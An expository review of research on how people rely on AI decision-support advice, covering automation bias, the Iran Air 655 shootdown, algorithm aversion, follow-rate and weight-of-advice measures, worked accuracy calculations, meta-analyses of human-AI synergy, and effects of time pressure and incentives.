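# How human decision-makers use AI advice, and what research has not yet tested

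## Trust, reliance and the two ways of misusing advice

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, pilots and military officers work with such systems, and many newer ones use artificial intelligence. For example, a radiologist may see no fracture on a wrist X-ray, but the software marks one. She can change her reading or keep it. Much of the research on AI advice examines how often people in her position switch, and whether they switch when they should.

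Suppose a later scan shows whether the wrist is broken. Researchers call such an independently known correct answer the ground truth, and they use it to classify her possible mistakes. If the wrist is broken and she kept her reading, she rejected correct advice in favor of her own wrong answer, which is underreliance. If the wrist is not broken and she switched, she followed wrong advice, which is overreliance.

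A hospital could try to reduce overreliance by warning its radiologists that the software makes mistakes. They might then change their judgement less often in response to its marks, whether right or wrong, and so avoid some false alarms but miss some real fractures. The hospital could instead show them the kinds of image on which the software fails, to help them reject more of the wrong marks while still accepting the right ones. A study that counts only how often radiologists agree with the software cannot show whether they are following less advice overall or getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

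The difference also determines how useful it is to have a "human in the loop", a person who must approve, or can reject, what a system proposes before it takes effect. A person who approves everything adds delay without any protection, and one who rejects proposals at random makes a good system worse.

### Trust is a belief, reliance an action

In this field, trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. Researchers measure it by whether, or how far, the person's decision moves towards the system's recommendation.

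*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard account of how trust and reliance are connected. In their model, beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether operators use the system. A design change that raises trust scores may therefore not change behaviour, and a study that measures only trust does not show how much people rely on the system.

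Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also consider how finely a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. Suppose the radiologist's software is excellent on wrists and poor on ribs, and she trusts it moderately on both. Her trust is about right on average, but too low for wrists and too high for ribs.

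Poorly calibrated trust causes problems whether it is too high or too low, and Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit of installing them. Lee and See call these failures "misuse" and "disuse", older terms that correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance.

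### Automation bias in the control room and the cockpit

Engineers met these problems well before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) looked at process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, where computers had taken over routine control. Designers had automated what they knew how to automate, which left operators mostly to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people do both tasks badly. Manual skill decays without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may have only a novice's skill when the system fails. Vigilance experiments had also found that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

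A company installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator or takes more into account, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge asked on what basis the operator could choose which decisions to accept if human judgment was inadequate for the task.

Psychologists later used the term automation bias for the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. It takes two forms. A person makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, as when the radiologist accepts a fracture mark on a sound wrist. A person makes an omission error by failing to act because no alert came, as when the software fails to mark a fracture and she looks no further. Omission errors are easy to overlook in an account of advice because the system has given none, but the person treats the lack of an alert as a recommendation to do nothing.

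Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both forms in a simulated cockpit. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest figures. It appears to describe the same experiment, since the sample size and error rates match. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that required a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

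Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though these contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them. The result for missed events is easier to interpret because it has a comparison group, while the result for wrong instructions has none because students without the aid received no instructions.

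In the NASA report, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, and students without it averaged 83.68, although Skitka and colleagues report in their published abstract that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. So an aid can improve overall performance even when automation bias is severe. Whether it is worth using depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. These totals give every event the same weight, but no airline would treat an engine fire and a routine radio call as equally important.

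The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. Asked afterwards how often it had been right, they said about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. They may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and discounted what they saw. Skitka treated these as rival explanations, and they call for different remedies.

Pilots showed a gap between belief and action similar to the one found in undergraduates. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false message of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of them shut the engine down in response to the message, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The review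 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports complacency, a lapse in monitoring a system, in both naive and expert participants. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they normally do in a cockpit.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The opposite error can be just as deadly. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the tracks to the crew. Investigators later compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony.

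According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor, with its transponder (the radio device that identifies an aircraft) sending a civilian code. The ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter. In about the last minute, one sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

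The investigation supports the claim that the crew set aside correct Aegis data on the airliner's altitude and civilian code. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. The crew had to make that judgment. Aegis also contributed to their mistake. It picked up a single military transponder signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and an operator attached it to the airliner. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, adds that the computer had changed the airliner's track number. When the captain asked about the old number, he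 received a correct report about a different aircraft, a US Navy jet that was descending.

The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that this one item settled the decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The captain had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to decide.

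The crew's error was underreliance, but it was probably not algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is at least as good as the alternative. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the crew disliked machine data as such. They already expected an attack, and the investigators' experts suggested that people under such stress may reject facts that do not fit what they expect. The crew then gave more weight to what their colleagues said than to a number on a screen. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had watched the same aircraft climb and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes* crew had a better picture from their more advanced radar.

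### Rejecting algorithms and preferring them

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from research on forecasting, where statistical models often predict better than people do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

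Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the reverse. In six experiments, lay people moved their judgments further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. They still gave advice from either source less weight than it deserved.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had watched an algorithm err, whereas Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice labelled as an algorithm's. A person could easily prefer algorithms at first and lose that preference after seeing one make a mistake. Both results also concern how much people use an algorithm, not whether they use it on the right occasions, and people may do badly at that whether they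 favour algorithms or are averse to them. Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but that a person without automation bias need not be averse to algorithms.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

The word "AI" now covers systems that give the person different roles. A classifier assigns a case to one of a fixed set of categories and gives a single recommendation, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". The cockpit aid was only a scripted program, but it looked much the same to its users. This arrangement suits experiments because the person can state an opinion before seeing the advice, every participant can see identical advice, and the researcher can score the result against the ground truth.

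A language model, which is trained on text and answers in sentences, does not meet most of these conditions. Its advice depends on how the person words the question, and it may change when the person objects. Many people will ask before they have formed a view, so there is no first opinion against which to measure a switch. The model also gives reasons, and its wording can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Lee and See had already collected evidence that people respond to computers socially. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and software with more tentative phrasing tended to appeal to submissive ones. A classifier that gives only a label has little scope to produce such effects.

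An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Suppose a hospital analyst asks an agent to predict which patients will soon return. The agent discards incomplete records, decides what counts as a return, picks a statistical method, and asks her to approve the method, which is only one of perhaps dozens of choices it made. If discarding the records caused an error and she misses it, she makes the same kind of omission error as the students. An important difference is that the students had gauges they knew to be accurate, while the tables she would use for checking come from the agent's own earlier steps. Bainbridge foresaw part of this problem. She wrote that an operator who disagrees with a computer can trace back through its decisions to find the source of the disagreement only if the computer uses methods, and works at a speed, that the operator can follow.

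The conference paper *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats calibrating trust in agents, in settings with many sources and little time, as a central problem for human-factors research. It is hard to predict from classifier studies even whether errors will increase or decrease. A conversation may expose a weak argument or make it more convincing. An agent that often stops for approval gives the analyst more chances to catch a mistake, but also more requests that the analyst may approve without checking.

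## How reliance is measured and what it does to accuracy

In most experiments on AI advice, a person answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. The researchers pick questions with known answers and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. They then count how often people switched when the advice differed from their first answer. Psychologists used this method to study advice between people before they used it to study advice from machines.

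Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran a typical experiment of this kind in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 people online and gave each person two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with five possible answers per question. After answering, participants read advice from the language model GPT-4o arguing for one of the answers. The researchers had prepared right and wrong versions of the advice and chose between them at random, so about half of it was wrong, regardless of how accurate the model would have been by itself. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer, both before and after the advice.

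The follow rate is the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the advice, and researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. In one experiment, participants who saw the advice in its plain form followed right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice (66% versus 56%). Across the whole experiment, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if participants had ended up with the right answer whenever either they or the model had it.

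Researchers can't tell whether a person followed advice or already agreed with it unless they record the person's answer before giving the advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a verdict said to come from an AI or from other people, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants gave only one answer per face. On average, the answers of those shown AI verdicts agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct verdicts and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues concluded that people had used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

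The figures do not support that conclusion. In an earlier study, people who judged such faces without guidance were right 67% of the time. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the verdicts would still agree with about 27 of the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones. The participants agreed with roughly four more right verdicts and five more wrong ones than that. They seem to have moved towards the guidance about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and their accuracy, at 66%, was no better than that of people without guidance.

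Asking people for a first answer makes them think about the question before they see the advice. Bo and colleagues point out that follow rates may therefore differ among the many language model users who skip this step.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

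Suppose a hospital manager expects 40 admissions tomorrow, a forecasting system predicts 60, and she settles on 45. She raised her estimate by 5, and the system's forecast was 20 higher than her first estimate, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she kept her own estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the system's. The weight is below 0 if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she moves past it.

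The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then very small. Bo and colleagues also had participants guess the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. One participant guessed 600, saw advice of 544, and changed the guess to 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers discarded weights above 5 or below −5.

Different responses to advice can also produce the same average weight. The mean would be 0.5 if everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or if half the group adopted it and half ignored it. In the jar task, many participants were at one extreme or the other. Participants moved at least slightly towards the advice in 80% of cases, more than halfway in 61%, and almost all the way in 33%. A summary could report any of these figures as the rate at which people relied on the AI.

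The weight of advice also doesn't show whether people were right to move toward the advice. The advice about the jars ranged from much too low to much too high, and participants' average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Right and wrong are also less clear-cut for numbers than for yes-or-no answers. If a jar holds 403 chickpeas and a person guesses 200, advice of 300 is wrong, but following it brings her closer to the correct number.

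### From follow rates to accuracy

Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI system answers 85% correctly. Suppose their errors are also independent, so the questions the person gets wrong are no harder for the AI than the others. Both are right on 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of questions. Only the person is right on 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%, and only the AI is right on 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5%. Both are wrong on the remaining 4.5%.

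If the person keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, only the disagreements matter, and these make up 36% of questions. Let s be her follow rate for right advice and w her follow rate for wrong advice. She keeps a right answer in a share 1 − w of the cases where only she is right, and she switches to a right answer in a share s of the cases where only the AI is right. Her accuracy with the AI is therefore:

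joint accuracy = 0.595 + 0.105(1 − w) + 0.255s

| What the person does when the AI disagrees | s | w | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 0 | 70.0% |
| Follows half of the advice, right or wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.5% |
| Always follows the advice | 1 | 1 | 85.0% |
| Follows most right advice and half of the wrong advice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 87.7% |
| Follows all right advice and no wrong advice | 1 | 0 | 95.5% |

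Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong follows both at the same rate, r, so the formula reduces to 0.70 + 0.15r. Following more advice always improves this person's accuracy, because the AI is more accurate than she is, but only up to the AI's own 85%. To exceed that, she needs some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

How much ability she needs follows from the formula. The AI alone is right on 0.595 + 0.255 of questions. Subtracting this from the joint accuracy shows that the person with AI does better than the AI alone only if

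0.105(1 − w) > 0.255(1 − s)

The left side is the share of questions on which she rightly overrules the AI, and the right side is the share on which she wrongly overrules it. Because 0.255 is about 2.4 times 0.105, she must reject wrong advice more than about 2.4 times as often as right advice to beat the AI. With s = 0.9 and w = 0.5, she rejects it five times as often, so she does beat the AI. Participants who saw plain advice in the LSAT experiment rejected wrong advice only 1.3 times as often as right advice. At their follow rates, she would score 81% here, well above her accuracy alone but below the AI's.

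A more accurate AI makes the condition harder to meet. If the system is right 95% of the time, the person must reject wrong advice more than eight times as often as right advice. Someone who still follows right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time would reach 93.9% accuracy, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone. So a person who improves the results of one system can worsen those of a more accurate successor without changing her behaviour.

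Assuming independent errors overstates how often the person can correct the AI, since some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose she and the original system are both right on 65% of questions instead of 59.5%, with their separate accuracies unchanged. She is then right and the AI wrong on only 5% of questions. Follow rates of 0.9 and 0.5 would give 85.5% accuracy, barely more than the 85% the AI achieves alone.

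The formula also applies to the earlier example of a hospital that warns its radiologists about the software's mistakes. Suppose the warning lowers both follow rates by 0.2, from 0.9 to 0.7 for right advice and from 0.5 to 0.3 for wrong advice. Accuracy then falls from 87.7% to 84.7%, because right advice contradicts the radiologist more than twice as often as wrong advice does. The warning could still be worth giving if accepting a wrong "yes" from the software did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

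Published follow rates are hard to compare because researchers calculate them over different sets of cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts every final answer that matches the advice, including those where the participant might have given the same answer without it. This can make people seem better at judging advice than they are. Suppose a person's first answer matches 70% of the AI's right advice and 30% of its wrong advice, and she tosses a coin whenever they disagree. She follows half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice in those disagreements, so she has no skill at telling them apart. But her final answers match 85% of all right advice and 65% of all wrong advice, which makes her seem to have some. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed method. Ten compared final answers with the advice in all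 cases, and ten others looked only at cases where the first answer and the advice differed.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Counting a person's errors can also lead researchers to the wrong remedy. Suppose the person in the example follows 80% of all advice, right or wrong. She is right 82% of the time and the AI 85%, so she would do better to follow it more. But the AI was also wrong on most of the questions she got wrong, so a researcher who counted her errors would probably diagnose overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published studies and proposed a way to resolve it.

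They define a person's reliance level as the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she chooses its answer. They compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in cases of that kind, and always picks the one more likely to be right. This decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's, whichever is higher. The difference between benchmark and baseline is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

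Finally, Guo and colleagues compare the real person with a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as she does, but can choose the best cases in which to do so. If this constrained decision-maker scores below the benchmark, the person follows the AI too often or too rarely, and they call the shortfall reliance loss. If the real person scores lower still, she follows the AI in the wrong cases, and they call that further shortfall discrimination loss.

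In the earlier example, the benchmark is 95.5% if we assume for simplicity that the details of each case reveal who is right. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 71% of disagreements. A person with follow rates of 0.9 and 0.5 follows it in 78% and scores 87.7%. A rational decision-maker who also had to follow it in 78% would accept all the right advice and a little of the wrong advice, and would score 92.8%. The person therefore falls 7.8 points short of the benchmark, of which 2.7 are reliance loss and 5.1 are discrimination loss. Telling her to follow the AI less often could recover at most the 2.7 points. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the possible gain over the baseline, here 10.5 points.

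Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either the people or the AI alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that overreliance had kept them from doing even better. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants had followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person who combined its judgments with theirs would have done almost no better than the AI alone. An experiment like that can show whether people defer to a better system, but it is a poor test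 of whether people and AI can do better together.

In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. Those who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people recognise the AI's mistakes.

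The benchmark is difficult to estimate when almost every case is unique, as with written questions. Guo and colleagues used a method that tends to overestimate it, then confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative one. Their framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not apply to a manager who expects 40 admissions, sees the system predict 60, and settles on 45.

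### What trust questionnaires predict

It would be convenient if people's stated trust predicted what they do, because questionnaires are much cheaper than experiments with known right answers. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) tested this while developing a new questionnaire. British participants read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting. They then read advice from a language model, chose again, and answered questions about trust.

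For 146 participants, the advice differed from their first decision. Among them, trust in that particular piece of advice correlated at 0.35 with switching to it. The correlation was 0.24 for a widely used scale of trust in automated systems, and 0.07 for a scale of people's general tendency to trust technology. Even the strongest of these correlations explains only about 12% of the variation in who switched. It may also be inflated, because participants rated their trust in the advice after deciding, and some may have reported trusting it because they had just taken it.

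Even a questionnaire that predicted switching perfectly would not show whether people switched at the right times. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, found that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in the weight of advice. Higher trust was a sign of willingness to follow advice rather than skill in judging it. Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept right advice but also less likely to reject wrong advice, so both s and w in the formula were higher.

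Raees and Papangelis similarly argue in their review that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, since people may rate a system highly merely because it agrees with them, or may have to use one they distrust. Their argument is mostly about what the measures mean, and they did not pool correlations between trust and behaviour across the 22 studies.

In the face experiment, attitudes did predict performance. Among participants with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those with human guidance, trust in other people did not predict performance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. But the guidance was right only half the time, and people were right about two-thirds of the time without it, so anyone who followed it more was likely to do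 worse. If the system had been right 85% of the time, the same attitudes might have predicted better performance. The two questionnaires also differed, since one covered opinions about AI and the other covered belief in people's honesty, which has little to do with their ability to recognise a synthetic face.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. The largest on this subject is in *AutoAnalysis*, for which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to update their 2024 meta-analysis. The original covered 74 studies, mostly of systems that did not use generative AI. The update covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators, and almost none of its studies were in the original. As of October 2026, it included 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, each a measured difference in performance.

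Vaccaro and colleagues use these data to test for augmentation, where people with AI do better than people alone, and synergy, where they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. In the worked example, the person who followed half of all advice achieved augmentation without synergy, because her score of 77.5% was higher than the 70% she scored alone but lower than the AI's 85%.

Vaccaro and colleagues put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a small correction for small samples. If people alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65.3, then g is 0.53.

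That is also the average for augmentation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. For synergy, g was −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18, so people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The 2024 figures were 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The pattern therefore still holds with generative AI, although the two sets of studies differ too much to show whether people have become better or worse at working with AI.

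The estimate for synergy is based on much less evidence. It uses only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how well the AI did alone. Their experiments can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's performance alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the estimate for synergy shrank to −0.20 but remained clearly negative.

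Results also varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues report heterogeneity of 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy, which means that almost all of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The studies include writing, programming and creative work as well as decisions, and they measure speed as well as quality. A hospital could not use the average of −0.35 to predict how its radiologists would do with a particular system. The meta-analysis compares performance, not how often people followed advice, so it cannot show whether people fell short of the AI by rejecting too much advice or by accepting the wrong advice.

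To explain the variation, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that went with better results. People gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI divided the work. People recruited through online work platforms benefited less. These comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for making many of them. The features also overlap, so studies that divided the work may have used different tasks or better systems.

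The 2024 analysis found that synergy was positive when people were better than the AI and negative when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people start from their own answer and only sometimes give it up. Keeping their own answer loses little accuracy when they are better than the AI, but a lot when they are worse.

Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The average gain of 0.53 may therefore be somewhat too high, although a standard method for detecting missing studies found none.

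Having AI agents select papers from 15,495 records, read them and extract the numbers adds other risks. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a model from a different company check random samples of the same size. The second model agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, where the disagreements arose because it could not open the text. It found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers, but that result is still consistent with errors in up to about 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that two models can make the same mistake, and call for larger independent audits.

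The experiments may also underestimate how well people could learn to use AI advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with a median of 30 questions, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. Most participants therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, which they needed to know to reject its advice at the right times.

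## How time limits and rewards change reliance

Most experiments on AI advice let people take as long as they like, and many pay nothing extra for a right answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI, and only 52 of them mentioned bonuses. An emergency doctor or an air-defence officer may have little time and a lot at stake. Researchers often call both conditions "pressure", but a shortage of time and a reason to be careful could have opposite effects on how much people rely on AI.

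A deadline reduces the time a person has to check advice. If working out an answer takes a minute and reading the AI's answer takes five seconds, someone with 30 seconds can't finish the work, and accepting the AI's answer is often more sensible than guessing. But using advice takes time too. A person who has already reached an answer must read the advice, notice that it differs and think again, and will probably keep the first answer if there isn't enough time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues that fits this reasoning. People usually followed the advice less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it, while shortening the time before their first answer had no consistent effect.

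A reward for accuracy gives people a reason to put more effort into checking AI advice, without changing how much time they have. This should help them accept right advice and reject wrong advice, if checking lets them tell the two apart. Rereading a hotel review, for example, does little for someone who cannot tell real reviews from fake ones. A penalty for errors can also make people anxious, which sometimes makes them perform worse.

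### Following more when time is short

In their own experiments, Swaroop and colleagues had online participants play doctors to sick aliens. Participants had to work out the best medicine from each alien's list of symptoms and its own set of if-then rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise an inferior or wrong one. Under time pressure, participants saw an overall countdown and a 60-second timer for each alien, which turned red at zero but did not stop them from answering.

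In the first experiment, the same people worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks. The timers made no significant difference to how often they accepted poor recommendations. But people who had worked with timers kept hurrying after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In a second experiment with 316 people, each person therefore worked either with timers throughout or without any. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people agreed with 41% of the AI's poor recommendations without timers and 59% with them. When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the increase was smaller, from 36% to 44%.

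The timers slightly lowered the average score of people who saw the recommendation from the start, from 77% to 74%, and cut their time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. The score of people who had no AI fell much more, from 66% to 51%. Accepting more advice, including more bad advice, was a reasonable way to save time with an AI that was usually right. Swaroop and colleagues reported accuracy, speed and overreliance, but not how often participants followed the best recommendations, so their figures can't be used to tell whether the timers also made people worse at distinguishing good advice from bad.

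In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals on a task from their own work, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Twenty-five of the participants were pathologists, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience. Each assessed 20 images alone, then the same 20 two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

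The mean weight of advice was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the limit had no effect). The change is small in practice. If a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI's estimate was 40%, then at these weights her final estimate would be 29.6% without the limit and 30.8% with it.

Part of that small rise may not reflect reliance. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that ignores direction. It divides the distance the estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. A pathologist who goes from 20% to 10% when the AI says 40% gets a weight of 0.25, although she moved away from the advice. Pathologists made the two estimates two weeks apart, so some would have changed without any advice, and hurried estimates probably vary more than careful ones. In a second analysis,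 which did take direction into account, the AI's estimate also had more weight under the time limit (0.48 compared with 0.41). Noisier first estimates could inflate that figure too, because they predict the final estimate less well.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants were right alone but wrong after seeing wrong advice. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. They found 19 such cases among 280 estimates without the time limit and 19 among 280 with it. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the limit and 28 with it, which they interpret as more severe automation bias. But each average comes from only 19 errors that varied widely in size, so chance could easily produce a difference that large.

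Across all images, the pathologists' average error was still lower with the AI and a ten-second limit (12.2 points) than with no AI and no time limit (13.6 points). Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and another in which they relied on it less.

Deadlines at work are usually hours or days away, not seconds. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 experienced freelance programmers to build small web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers had a language model estimate how many steps a typical person would have needed without AI, then calculated the share of steps that the tools had saved. That share averaged 45% with the one-hour limit and 31% with four hours. But the study was mainly a test of this new measure. The researchers assumed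 that time pressure increases reliance and took the higher share as a sign that the measure works, so the result is weak independent evidence for that assumption. The measure also reflects how much work people handed over, regardless of whether the AI did it correctly.

### A deadline and a penalty for judging hotel reviews

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared a time limit with a financial penalty in the same people. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time. Each right answer earned a 50-cent bonus. For some reviews, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. For others, participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. A third of the participants saw only the verdict, a third also saw the words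 that had influenced it highlighted, and a third also saw a justification written by ChatGPT.

The penalty made people more careful but not noticeably more accurate. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Haduong and Smith had recorded first answers, so they could also measure how often people took right advice and resisted wrong advice. With the penalty, people who saw only the verdict resisted wrong advice slightly less often. Those who read ChatGPT's justifications did slightly worse on both measures, while those who saw highlighted words took right advice more often and resisted wrong advice as often as without the penalty.

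The extra care may have achieved little because participants could not check much. People judging these reviews without help are right only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Every condition in the study also included a bonus, so it shows the effect of adding a penalty to an existing reward.

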